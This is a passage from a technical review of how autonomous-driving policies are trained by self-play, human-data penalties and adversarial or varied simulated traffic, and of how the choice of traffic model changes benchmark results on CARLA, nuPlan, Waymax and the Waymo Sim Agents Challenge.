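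On three CARLA benchmarks, the two Tartu policies scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, compared with 92 to 99 for GigaFlow. Most of this difference came from errors other than collisions between vehicles. The Tartu policy with fewer such collisions hit other vehicles in CARLA about as often as GigaFlow's policy did, and lost points mainly through missed turns, red lights and stop signs. Many of its red-light violations came from a difference in definitions, because CARLA penalised cars that had crossed the line before the light turned red but were not yet fully in the junction. In Waymax, where the traffic used IDM, the gap in collisions was clearer, at 2.2% of scenes compared with 0.43% for GigaFlow.

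Not all of this should be attributed to self-play itself. The Tartu networks were about a tenth the size of GigaFlow's. One trained on 57 years of driving and the other on 630, compared with about 9,500 for GigaFlow, which also trained on variants of CARLA's own maps. Sisask and colleagues also describe no counterpart to GigaFlow's inattentive and randomly braking drivers. Those drivers may have discouraged GigaFlow's policy from relying on cooperation, but there are too many other differences for the comparison to establish that.

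### Adding half an hour of human driving

Another way to steer self-play towards human conventions is to give it a little human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues first fitted a policy to a small amount of recorded driving by imitation. They then froze this human-based policy and trained a new one by self-play, with a penalty for departing from it. In each situation that the new policy reached, the penalty was

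λ × Σ h(a) × ln(h(a) / π(a))

Here h(a) is the probability the human-based policy gives action a, π(a) is the probability the new policy gives it, and the sum runs over all actions. The researchers set λ, the strength of the penalty, to 0.075.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human-based policy waits 90% of the time at a junction and goes the other 10%. If the new policy waits only 10% of the time, the sum is about 1.76. If it waits 80% of the time, the sum is about 0.04. The new policy therefore incurs almost no penalty for departing a little from human habits, but a large one for reversing them.

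Like the expert in DAgger, the human-based policy provides a training signal in the situations that the learner itself reaches, but it drives poorly. When the version fitted to 30 minutes of data drove one car among replayed human traffic, it reached its destination without a collision or leaving the road in only about 37% of scenes. The self-play policy trained with its help did so in about 97%. Self-play taught the driving skills, and the human data only had to favour some ways of driving over others. Where two conventions earn the same reward, even a weak preference can determine which one the policy learns, which may be why so little data was enough.

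The main test used 10,000 recorded nine-second scenes. The policy drove one car while everything else followed its recorded path. Under the scoring rules, a collision counted as the tested car's fault if that car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
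| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 52 days (full dataset) | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Using between 30 minutes and 3 hours of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by about two thirds, to well below the level reached by imitation on the full dataset. The differences between 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours are within the uncertainty. The crashes also became milder. Under plain self-play, 23.3% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% with the penalty.

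The benefit looks smaller if other failures count too. With 30 minutes of data, the policy left the road more often than under plain self-play. Its off-road and at-fault collision rates add up to 2.1%, compared with 2.7% for plain self-play. Collisions that were not the policy's fault also rose, from 0.6% to 1.3%. One likely reason is that the policy drove more slowly, and cars following a recorded path cannot brake for a slower car in front.

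Replayed humans never react to the tested car, so the table includes some collisions that a real driver would have avoided. But a policy can also pull out too close to a replayed car and get hit from behind without being at fault under the scoring rule. Pulling out too close is one of the most important errors to count for an AV that is learning to merge.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from sharing human conventions about who goes first. Plain self-play rewards a car for arriving sooner, so its cars drove very fast. They finished in 3.8 seconds on average, while those with the penalty took 6.4 seconds. The slower cars also kept larger gaps and cut in less. The experiment did not include a policy that simply drove more slowly, which might have avoided many of the same collisions.

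In difficult traffic, the policies trained with 30 minutes or more of human driving lost almost all of their advantage over imitation in at-fault collisions. In the 200 scenes where the tested car's path crossed the most other paths, they had at-fault collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of runs, compared with 2.7% for imitation on the full dataset and 4.9% for plain self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues write that their policies' lead held up by the same margins, but their figures for at-fault collisions do not support this. The policies still had fewer at-fault collisions than plain self-play, and they reached their destination without an incident far more often than imitation did.

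### Whether human recordings are necessary

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) had already used human driving to guide self-play, but with a large model trained on Waymo's recordings rather than a small policy fitted to half an hour of driving. The large model can observe the whole scene, whereas each self-play car observes only its surroundings.

Chang and colleagues' penalty swaps h and π in the formula, which changes what the policy learns. Suppose people at a junction go half the time and wait half the time. Under this penalty, a policy that always goes is penalized by ln 2, or about 0.69, before weighting. Under Cornelisse and colleagues' version, the penalty would be infinite because the policy never waits. Chang and colleagues' penalty mainly discourages actions that people rarely take, while Cornelisse and colleagues' also pushes the policy to keep every option that people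 use.

Guidance from the large model raised the score of self-play from 0.710 to 0.741 on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which rates, from 0 to 1, how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. Guidance from a weaker model, which itself scored only 0.636, still produced a self-play policy that scored 0.732. This fits the finding that self-play needs only a rough indication of how people drive.

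The collision rate, though, fell only from 3.8% to 3.6%. In this test, the policy drives all the vehicles, so it mostly meets copies of itself, and they can avoid each other without following any human convention.

*TerraZero* suggests that recordings of human driving may not be necessary, at least for good benchmark results. Wu and colleagues used the road layouts from real recordings but none of the driving. They varied the rewards, as GigaFlow did, and added road users that were not copies of the policy, including cautious and assertive IDM cars, crashed vehicles, and pedestrians who step into the road away from crossings. This was partly to keep the policy from learning habits that work only with copies of itself.

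For vehicles, the resulting policy matched *SPACeR* on realism, at 0.740, and collided in 0.6% of cases. For pedestrians and cyclists, it scored 0.688 to *SPACeR*'s 0.729, so human data still helped there. A separate *TerraZero* policy scored 94.19 on nuPlan, slightly above GigaFlow. On InterPlan, a harder set of scenes with roadworks, accidents and dense lane changes, it scored 70.87, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier method.

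Engineers still had a large influence on this policy, since they wrote the rewards for staying in lane and the rules for the added road users. The nuPlan traffic also uses IDM, so the policy had already practised with the kind of driver it met in the test. Its success shows that careful design can replace recorded driving on these benchmarks, but does not show that the policy gives way when a person would expect it to.

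The realism score doesn't settle that either. Chang and colleagues describe a simulated car that lost points for driving straight on where the recorded car had turned into a car park, although the simulated car stayed on the road and did nothing wrong. In Cornelisse and colleagues' comparison, the imitation model trained on the full dataset had the highest realism score, 0.755, but more at-fault collisions than the policy trained by self-play with half an hour of human driving.

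### Training against replayed drivers instead

Self-play may not be necessary for a good result against replayed traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning with replayed humans as the only other traffic. When tested among replayed humans, these policies had at-fault collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, a lower rate than that of any self-play policy in the table. The rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves.

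The researchers take this as evidence that training with partners that react and change makes a policy more robust. The result also shows that a low collision rate can depend heavily on training with the same kind of driver as in the test. A policy trained only among replayed cars can learn to stay out of their way, but it cannot learn which drivers would have made room for it.

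## Training among simulated drivers who may not give way

To learn which drivers will make room, a policy has to train among drivers who react to it, some of whom make room and some of whom don't. GigaFlow partly met this requirement by giving each car its own random penalty for crashing. Other researchers have built their training around drivers who may refuse to give way.

The share of simulated drivers who refuse to give way affects what the AV learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pulling into a gap gains 1 point if the driver behind makes room and loses 10 if not, while waiting scores 0. If the AV cannot tell the drivers apart, pulling in is worthwhile only when fewer than about 9% of them refuse. If 5% refuse on the road but 20% refuse in training, the policy learns to wait every time and gives up an average of 0.45 points at each gap. To avoid that loss, the AV has to judge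 from a car's movement how likely its driver is to make room.

### Two cars in a narrow street

Killing, Villaflor and Dolan (2021), in *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*, trained policies on a simulated residential street where two cars approach each other between rows of parked cars and one has to pull into a gap. Neither car has priority, and they cannot communicate.

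Each driver has a cooperativeness c, which the simulator draws at random between 0 and 0.5. Once the cars are within 80 metres of each other, a driver's reward at each step is

((1 − c) × own speed + c × other car's speed) / 10

A driver with a c of 0 gains only from their own progress, and one with a c of 0.5 doesn't mind who goes first. Getting through earns 8 points. A collision loses points equal to the car's speed in metres per second, with a minimum of 3, and running out of time loses 3. The car can carry on at up to 8 metres per second, pull over, or stop where it is. It chooses again at irregular intervals of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so neither driver knows when the other will next decide.

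The policy receives distances and relative speeds from simulated ultrasonic sensors and radar, along with its own position, controls and cooperativeness, but not the other driver's cooperativeness, c. During training only, a second network called the critic receives c and estimates how good each option is against that particular driver. The policy learns to choose the options the critic rates highly, as far as its own sensors allow. For example, if cars that slow down early near a gap mostly have a high c, the policy learns to keep going when the other car slows early. It does this through learned reactions to movement, without ever calculating a value for c.

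If the policy reacts wrongly, it can pull over or stop at its next decision, but that may be too late, since two cars at full speed get almost 5 metres closer in 0.3 seconds. The researchers do not report how often the policy misjudged the other driver or what happened when it did. Their success rate also does not separate collisions from runs in which time ran out. The project's web page, *High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*, shows two uncooperative cars playing chicken and two very cooperative ones hesitating because neither has a preference about who goes first.

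These cases were rare. The best policy, with its own c set to 0.3, got through 99.5% of the time across the whole range of other drivers, and many versions saved during training averaged 99.1%. A rule that calculated how far each car could safely get succeeded 96.4% of the time, and a simpler rule that pulled over when the other car came within 90 metres had a success rate of 89.1%. The rules mostly failed when both cars had the same options. The learned policies could break such ties, and the researchers attribute this to the policies' use of small details in the other car's movement.

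Copies of one policy might score this well by relying on a convention that only they share. To check, Killing and colleagues paired policies from separate training runs, and these pairs still succeeded 99.05% of the time. This is good evidence against a convention peculiar to one run, although every run used the same rewards and the same range of drivers. The drivers in that range were at worst selfish, so none gained anything by blocking the other car.

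The policies never drove among human drivers either. *Reinforcement Learning based Negotiation-aware Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) did test a learned planner for narrow lanes on a real vehicle. The paper reports that it finished sooner than a planner that always predicted the same distance ahead, possibly because it hesitated less. Such a demonstration shows that the method can run on a real car but gives little idea of how often it would fail.

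### Merging with help from other AVs

An AV can also be the one deciding whether to make room. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) simulated a motorway with four AVs, 20 human-driven cars and a car that needed to merge from the slip road. The AVs' reward used social value orientation to weigh their own progress against everyone else's, and added a bonus when the merge succeeded. The bonus outweighed the other terms, so the AVs mainly learned to get that car onto the motorway. In one run, an AV slowed and moved over to open a space, while the other AVs sped up.

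A human-driven car failed to merge in 12.2% of runs with four altruistic AVs, and in most runs with self-interested ones. Among self-interested AVs, an AV on the slip road did better than the human-driven car because it took more risks, but it still failed more than a third of the time. *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) reports a related experiment in which a merging AV failed more than half the time among self-interested AVs, and almost never when the others valued its progress.

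Cars in the simulator cannot stop, so one that fails to merge hits a barrier at the end of the slip road and counts as a crash. With the four altruistic AVs, the crash rate was 12.8%, barely above the rate of failed merges. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of whether cars could merge than of how safely they drove.

Unlike human drivers, the AVs also shared what their sensors detected over a radio link, though not their plans, and knew which of the surrounding vehicles were AVs. In a separate test, removing the information about which vehicles were AVs raised failed merges from 3.8% to 5.0%. Neither paper tests the AVs without the radio link, so its effect is unknown.

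The number of altruistic AVs mattered. When only one AV was altruistic, the human-driven car failed to merge in 74.4% of runs. This shows that the learned strategy is of little use to an AV that has no others around to help. But the researchers had designed the scene so that one AV could not succeed alone, so the figure does not measure how much a single considerate AV could achieve in ordinary traffic.

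The simulated humans also contributed to the self-interested AVs' poor results. IDM controlled their speed and reacts only to the vehicle ahead, so they did not slow down for a car still on the slip road. A second formula, MOBIL, determined when they changed lanes. Toghi and colleagues observe that the AVs learned not to expect help from human drivers. That expectation was correct in the simulator, but some real drivers do slow down, and selfish AVs might have caused fewer failed merges among them.

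Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, varied how aggressive these simulated drivers were. Aggressive drivers stayed 0.5 seconds behind the car ahead, moderate ones 1 second and conservative ones 3 seconds. Aggressive drivers would also change lanes even if the car behind had to brake at up to 12 metres per second squared, which is harder than most cars can brake.

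The researchers trained AVs among one type of simulated driver (conservative, moderate or aggressive) and tested them among the others. AVs trained among conservative drivers did worst when they met aggressive drivers. The researchers think this happened because the AVs had learned to rely on conservative drivers to make room unprompted. Training among moderate drivers, or among a mixture of all three types, carried over best to other drivers. The advantage of altruistic AVs over selfish ones grew as the human drivers became more aggressive.

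This is useful evidence that a policy can learn to rely too much on other drivers yielding if it trains among drivers who always give way. It is weaker evidence about which mixture of drivers would prepare an AV for real traffic. All three driver types follow the same two formulas with different settings, and the researchers did not fit them to recordings of people. The simulated drivers also never look at a phone or learn over repeated encounters that the AV will always brake.

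### Traffic that turns against the planner

In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained simulated vehicles to try to make an AV fail, which aggressive drivers don't do even when they get in its way. They started with a world model, here a network that had learned from recorded traffic to predict what each vehicle would do next. They then used a label to switch selected vehicles from ordinary traffic to attackers, and trained the attackers to reduce an existing planner's progress and safety.

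When two vehicles attack together, the training program has to work out how much each one contributed. It reruns the scene with one of them behaving normally:

contribution = planner's score without this attacker − planner's score with it

If the planner scores 0.4 against both attackers and 0.7 when the first one drives normally, the first attacker's contribution is 0.3. Attackers also get credit for their combined effect, because some attacks work only with two cars.

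Several limits keep the attacks plausible. At most two vehicles attack at once, and the second joins only if a trained classifier predicts that it will make the attack more effective. Attackers build their paths from the same set of short movements as ordinary traffic, and the program considers realism when it chooses those movements. The researchers found that always using two attackers disrupted the planner more but made the driving less realistic. These limits make it likely that a person could drive like an attacker, but not that anyone would want to. An attacker gains nothing except the planner's failure, so it resembles a hostile driver much more than an exploitative one.

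The researchers then froze the attackers and retrained the planner on versions of each scene with zero, one and two attackers. Training put extra weight on the attacks the new planner handled worst compared with the original planner. It also penalised the new planner if, in normal traffic, it scored below the original or departed far from the original's behaviour.

The two planners then drove through difficult scenes from nuPlan, with the world model controlling the other vehicles. Higher scores are better, including for collisions:

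| Planner | Traffic | Overall | Progress | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | normal | 75.86 | 87.93 | 89.15 |
| Original | hostile | 71.71 | 82.83 | 88.24 |
| Retrained | normal | 77.67 | 83.60 | 93.38 |
| Retrained | hostile | 74.53 | 79.07 | 91.54 |

The retrained planner outscored the original by 1.8 points in normal traffic and 2.8 in hostile traffic, so most of its improvement was not specific to attacks. It lost 3.1 points when the traffic turned hostile, compared with 4.2 for the original. Five other planners in the same test lost less, between 1.3 and 3.0 points, but the retrained planner still finished with the highest score. The attackers had learned to defeat the original planner and had no chance to adapt to the retrained one, so the test may overstate how well it handles attacks.

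On InterPlan, the set of scenes with roadworks and accidents, adversarial retraining raised the planner's score from 56.64 to 58.74. A rule-based planner in the same comparison scored 69.64, so the retraining did not make up for the retrained planner's other weaknesses.

### Pedestrians who cross anywhere

Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, trained a car together with 12 pedestrians. Each pedestrian learned when to go and when to wait. When one decided to go, the simulator picked at random whether it would use a marked crossing or jaywalk. The chance of jaywalking depended on a trait hidden from the car, and was 25% for the most reckless pedestrians.

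The car observed its own state, its goal, the lane and nearby pedestrians. It gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for a collision, with smaller penalties for faults such as speeding near people in the road. It earned nothing for stopping, so that it would not learn to yield forever. For comparison, the researchers trained another car among scripted pedestrians who never waited, then tested both cars with both kinds of pedestrian:

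| Car trained among | Pedestrians in the test | Reached goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted pedestrians | never wait | 65% | 20% |
| Scripted pedestrians | learned to wait | 65% | 16% |
| Learning pedestrians | never wait | 76% | 16% |
| Learning pedestrians | learned to wait | 78% | 14% |

In the headline result, collisions fell by 30%, from 20% to 14%, but part of that drop came from the pedestrians' behavior. They were rewarded for waiting when the car approached fast, and the comparison car also had fewer collisions among them. Among pedestrians who never waited, training together reduced the car's collisions from 20% to 16%. Each row of results covers only 500 runs, so that difference could be due to chance. The rise in goals reached, from 65% to 76%, is more convincing.

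The car did not learn to anticipate jaywalkers. It averaged 8.1 metres per second, close to its top speed, within 3 metres of them, compared with 5.4 near people on marked crossings. Jaywalking accounted for 13% of road crossings and 62% of collisions, so a jaywalker was about 11 times as likely to be in a collision as someone using a marked crossing.

Another result makes the role of jaywalking less clear. When the researchers removed it, the car still collided in 15% of runs, compared with 16% at the usual jaywalking rate. If jaywalking had caused 62% of the collisions, removing it should have cut the collision rate to about 6%. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy. When half of all crossings were jaywalks, however, the collision rate reached 28%.

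### Whether this training makes a policy timid

Training against difficult partners could make a policy too cautious for ordinary ones. Nie and colleagues measured this most clearly. In normal traffic, their retrained planner was more cautious than the original, with a progress score 4.3 points lower, but it had fewer collisions, which raised its collision score by 4.2 points, and its overall score rose. On a more ordinary selection of nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic, the overall score also rose slightly, from 90.04 to 90.71.

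That result depended on the penalties that protected normal driving. Without them, the planner did slightly better on one set of hard scenes, but its score on ordinary scenes fell to 88.60, below the original. Its collision score on ordinary scenes was also worse, at 96.40 compared with 98.08 with the penalties. Too much emphasis on attacks seems to have made the planner worse at ordinary driving, not just slower.

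Valiente and colleagues also tested AVs trained in aggressive traffic among conservative drivers. The AVs did best among the type of driver they had trained with, so their performance fell after this switch, but it fell less than when AVs moved from conservative to aggressive traffic. If engineers have to guess how drivers will behave, these results suggest it is better to overestimate their aggression than to underestimate it.

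How timid a car becomes also depends on its reward. In the narrow street, cars with a higher c took longer to get through. On the motorway, Toghi and colleagues found that AVs could be too altruistic as well as too selfish. A strongly altruistic AV held up the traffic behind it to protect the merging car, while a less altruistic one braked briefly and then drove past. In the pedestrian study, the car received no reward for stopping, and the car trained among learning pedestrians reached its goal more often.

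These measurements probably understate the long-term disadvantage of caution. In the narrow-street, motorway and attack tests, the other drivers do not remember the AV from one run to the next, so they cannot learn to take advantage of it. The pedestrians in Aryan and colleagues' study did adapt to the car, by learning to wait for it. They received a bonus for waiting, but the car also often failed to stop. If it had always stopped, the same training might have taught them to walk out in front of it.

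## Testing policies in traffic they were not trained with

The traffic model also matters in testing, where it can affect the result as much as the policy does, even in a closed-loop test, where the policy's actions determine what situation it meets next. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), Montali, Lambert and colleagues warn that two common kinds of simulated traffic err in opposite directions. Replayed vehicles seem far more aggressive than real drivers because they never leave their recorded paths, while IDM vehicles are too accommodating.

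### A formula that brakes for anyone ahead

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced IDM in 2000, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It models a single lane and sets each car's acceleration to

a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

where

s* = s₀ + v × T + v × Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is the driver's desired speed, and s is the gap to the vehicle in front. The desired gap s* is a minimum gap s₀ plus the distance the car covers in T seconds, with an extra allowance if the car is closing in on the vehicle in front at a speed of Δv. The remaining settings are the maximum acceleration a, the comfortable braking rate b, and δ, which controls how the acceleration tapers off near the desired speed.

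Suppose an IDM car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and would like to go at 15. With a headway of 1.5 seconds and a minimum gap of 2 metres, it wants 2 + 10 × 1.5 = 17 metres of space. An AV then cuts in 8 metres ahead at the same speed. If a is 1.5 and δ is 4, the car's acceleration becomes

1.5 × [1 − (10/15)⁴ − (17/8)²] ≈ −5.6 metres per second squared

That is close to an emergency stop, and the car brakes this hard every time because the formula has no term for stubbornness or inattention. If the AV cuts in 2 metres per second slower and b is 2, the formula gives a deceleration of about 11 metres per second squared, which is more than most cars can manage. A policy that pushes into gaps like this can score well in IDM traffic and still be dangerous in front of a driver who is looking at a phone.

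IDM cars yield much less readily to a vehicle that is not yet in their lane. In a junction scene from *nuPlan-R* (2025), by Peng, Yao and colleagues, one IDM car followed the centre of its lane into the tested car's path, and another took the right of way as if the tested car were not there. IDM cars therefore do not respond when an AV edges towards a gap to see whether the driver will make room, but they always give way if it barges in. This rewards barging in, when engineers would want a policy to learn almost the opposite.

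### Recorded drivers who cannot react

Replayed traffic is accurate as long as the AV does what the recording car did. Once the AV does something else, the other vehicles still react to the recording car. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,636 scenes in which an AV turns, changes lanes or changes speed differently from the recording car. With replayed traffic, at least one vehicle collided with the AV in 83% of them. The researchers picked scenes that required other vehicles to react, so the figure does not show how often replay goes wrong in general.

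Replay can also make a policy look better than it is. If the recorded driver behind slowed to let the recording car in, the replayed driver slows at the same moment for any AV that takes the same path, even if the AV pulls out in a way that would have made a real driver refuse to let it in.

Because replayed cars drive into the tested car from behind, benchmarks often count only at-fault collisions. Distelzweig and colleagues use rules based on those of nuPlan:

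- The tested car is at fault if it hits a stationary vehicle or closes in on one ahead.
- It is not at fault if it was standing still.
- If the contact comes from the side or from behind, it is at fault only if it was changing lanes.
- It is always at fault for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

The lane-change rule catches some bad merges but misses others, depending on when the collision happens. Suppose an AV takes 1.5 seconds to pull out 10 metres ahead of a replayed car that is going 5 metres per second faster. The replayed car hits the AV after 2 seconds, when the AV is already straight in its new lane, so the AV is not at fault under the rules. Counting every collision against the AV would instead penalise it for crashes that almost any real driver would have prevented. Neither method measures how safe the merge was, since that depends on what the driver behind would have done.

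### One policy in eight kinds of traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues built the BehaviorBench benchmark to measure how much the choice of traffic matters. They selected the 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings that scored highest for interaction, based on features such as crossing paths, time spent close to a collision, and braking or steering near other vehicles. They ran each scene with eight kinds of traffic. Four were IDM, log replay, copies of a self-play policy, and SMART, a model trained to imitate recorded human driving. The other four came from a second self-play policy, set to drive aggressively, normally, cautiously or in a mixture of the three styles.

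A run's score is

(no at-fault collision) × (stayed on the road) × (reached the destination) × (0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × lane alignment + 0.3 × lane centring)

Each of the first three terms is 1 or 0, so a single failure reduces the whole score to zero. The other terms range from 0 to 1, and the researchers multiply the average by 100. The table gives the results for a planner trained by ordinary self-play, and for a hybrid that combines it with a rule-based planner:

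| Traffic | Self-play: score | Self-play: at-fault collisions | Self-play: reached destination | Hybrid: score | Hybrid: at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 59.5 | 0.5% | 96.9% | 59.4 | 0.9% |
| Aggressive | 58.4 | 0.9% | 96.2% | 64.0 | 0.2% |
| Normal | 54.1 | 3.4% | 88.8% | 61.1 | 1.1% |
| Mixture of styles | 51.5 | 3.1% | 86.8% | 56.7 | 1.2% |
| SMART | 48.5 | 4.6% | 81.5% | 54.1 | 2.9% |
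| IDM | 46.7 | 4.0% | 80.2% | 48.5 | 0.5% |
| Cautious | 44.3 | 5.9% | 76.0% | 47.6 | 1.7% |
| Log replay | 38.8 | 21.2% | 63.7% | 41.7 | 14.6% |

The self-play planner had at-fault collisions in 5 of 1,000 scenes when the other cars ran copies of its policy, and in 40 when they were IDM cars. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it appeared even though IDM cars brake for anyone in front of them. IDM cars also stay in their lanes and ignore whatever is beside them, whereas a copy of the policy could have steered around the planner or sped up to get out of its way.

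With IDM traffic, the planner reached its destination in 17 percentage points fewer scenes, but its at-fault collisions rose by only 3.5 points, so most of the lost score came from other failures. These could include getting stuck and collisions that were not its fault.

The planner did well among aggressive drivers and badly among cautious ones, probably because aggressive drivers behaved more like the copies it had trained with than normal or cautious drivers did. The planner's training reward and the aggressive drivers' settings both had a small penalty for collisions and none for discomfort. Normal and cautious drivers had a much larger collision penalty.

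#### Whether more training would help

The researchers also tested the planner at intervals during its 100 billion training steps. Its at-fault collision rate stayed near zero when it drove among copies of itself. Among vehicles controlled by IDM, the rate was about ten times higher throughout and did not steadily improve. A more detailed reward, which included comfort and lane-keeping, widened the gap.

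This is good evidence that running the same self-play for longer does not prepare a policy for other drivers, at least up to the amount they tried. At a tenth of a second per step, their training comes to about 317 years of driving, compared with GigaFlow's 9,500. Distelzweig and colleagues treat GigaFlow as a partial exception because it gave its simulated drivers varied rewards, which they call a compelling solution. They add that it needs an enormous amount of training, and that engineers still have to decide how much to vary the rewards. They did not test GigaFlow's policy, so how well it would handle these eight kinds of traffic is unknown.

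#### What the hybrid adds

The hybrid first uses the rule-based planner, PDM, to generate 15 possible paths along its lane at different speeds. If every path would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the self-play policy takes over. The hybrid then tries out the policy's eight most likely actions for one second each and picks the best.

The hybrid scored higher than self-play alone in every kind of traffic except self-play's own, where the two were almost equal. With IDM traffic, it cut at-fault collisions from 4.0% to 0.5%, but reached its destination in only 66.7% of scenes, down from 80.2%. The hybrid ranks the self-play policy's actions with the benchmark's own scoring formula, which gives it an advantage on the score, so the drop in collisions is more convincing than the rise in the score. With replayed traffic, the hybrid still collided in 14.6% of scenes, and no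 amount of checking would prevent all of these collisions.

PDM alone had few collisions with IDM traffic (1.7%), but it reached its destination in only about a quarter of the interactive scenes, partly because it cannot change lanes. It scored higher than the self-play planner on 1,000 randomly chosen scenes (63.7 to 58.8) but much lower on the interactive scenes (24.0 to 46.7). The dataset and traffic model were the same in both comparisons, so the choice of scenes determined which planner did better.

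#### Cautious driving and collisions

In another test, Distelzweig and colleagues had the policy with adjustable styles drive the tested car among IDM traffic. The car collided most often on the aggressive setting. It collided slightly more often on the cautious setting than on the normal one, which the researchers attribute to hesitation in dense traffic.

That explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate caution. Both settings had the same penalty for colliding. The cautious setting required a slower arrival at the destination, put more weight on comfort and lane-keeping, and favoured a position off the centre of the lane. It describes a slow, smooth driver better than one that tries harder to avoid crashes. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a slower AV must be safer.

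### Learned traffic and the order of the planners

*nuPlan-R* replaces IDM with a diffusion model trained on recorded traffic. The model turns random noise into plausible paths step by step. To save computing time, it controls only the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested car, judged by their distance, relative speed and heading. The others repeat their recorded paths.

Peng and colleagues tested eight planners in both kinds of traffic. On a set of difficult scenes, the order changed considerably. The table shows the top five under IDM, along with a car that simply repeats the recorded human drive:

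| Driver of the tested car | Score with IDM traffic | Score with learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid (rules with some learning) | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| IDM (rules) | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Recorded human drive | 68.8 | 85.9 |

PlanTF rose from fifth place to second, and Diffusion-Planner rose from third to first. On randomly chosen scenes, the top four kept their order, and the two PDM planners still led with scores of about 90.5. So the change of traffic affected the rankings most where the tested car had to deal with other drivers.

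Peng and colleagues conclude that learned traffic evaluates planners more fairly and that learned planners do better in it. Four of the five learned planners they tested did better, but the fifth, RasterModel, scored lower on both sets of scenes. The rule-based planners may well have benefited from IDM's predictability, since PDM uses IDM to generate its own paths.

But learned planners may get a similar advantage from learned traffic. If both have learned from similar human recordings, each is likely to behave as the other's training data would suggest. The clearest example is a replay of the recorded human drive. On random scenes, it scored 75.9 with IDM traffic and 94.3 with learned traffic, although the tested car did exactly the same thing both times. The replayed car could not respond when an IDM car departed from the recording, whereas much of the *nuPlan-R* traffic repeated or resembled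 the recording. The higher score shows that the learned traffic stays closer to what happened on the road, but not that it would respond correctly to a planner that does something new.

### Why realistic motion does not guarantee realistic reactions

Entrants to the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge receive about a second of recorded traffic, with up to 128 road users, and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times. The organisers then use those 32 simulations to estimate how probable the real events were.

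They use nine measures, including speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and distance to the edge of the road. For each measure, they sort the simulated values into bins and find the share p_t that falls into the same bin as the recorded value at time t. The score for one road user on that measure is

m = exp[(1/T) × Σ log p_t]

which is a kind of average over the T moments. If half the simulated values match the recording for the first four seconds and an eighth of them match afterwards, m is √(0.5 × 0.125) = 0.25. The final score is a weighted average of the nine measures, with collisions and road departures counting double.

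This method allows for people doing different things in the same situation. With one of the organisers' own models, 32 varied futures scored 11% higher than 32 copies of the most likely future. Even an exact copy of the recording scored only 0.722 under the 2023 rules, because real speeds and positions vary over eight seconds and p_t is rarely 1, so a score of 0.7 can be close to the practical limit.

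The score does not measure how traffic reacts to an independent AV, because entrants also control the AV. They must use separate programs for the AV and the traffic, but both can come from the same model and make the same predictions. If the model predicts that the AV will wait at a junction, its AV usually does wait, and the cars that go ahead based on that prediction do not have to brake. Montali and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest testing entries with AV policies that the entrants do not control.

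They also point out that several entrants designed their programs to avoid collisions. This makes traffic look sensible, but real traffic includes distracted drivers, and a bad AV policy should sometimes crash in simulation. Some methods discard simulated futures with collisions, which could hide crashes caused by the AV. According to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), the challenge scores only a selected subset of road users, so that paper also measures abnormal events among everything that moves.

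#### Giving the AV an independent path

*ReactSim-Bench* controls the AV separately from the traffic. The AV follows a path that differs from the recording, and the traffic model has to respond without access to the AV's next moves. Zhang and colleagues counted the surrounding vehicles that caused a collision with the AV. The average per scene was 0.98 for replayed traffic, 0.62 for the early diffusion model CTG, and between 0.14 and 0.23 for five other learned models.

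SMART caused 0.0125 such collisions per scene when it controlled everything and 0.142 when the AV was independent, about 11 times as many. Part of the increase arose because the researchers chose paths for the AV that would create conflicts. Still, a developer who saw only the lower figure would have a poor idea of how the model responds to unexpected behavior.

The clearest example of a less realistic model reacting better is MTR, compared with CTG. MTR's predicted positions were on average 2.55 metres from the recording, compared with 1.94 metres for CTG, yet it caused less than a quarter as many collisions with the independent AV. Even so, the three models that stayed closest to the recordings also had the three lowest collision counts.

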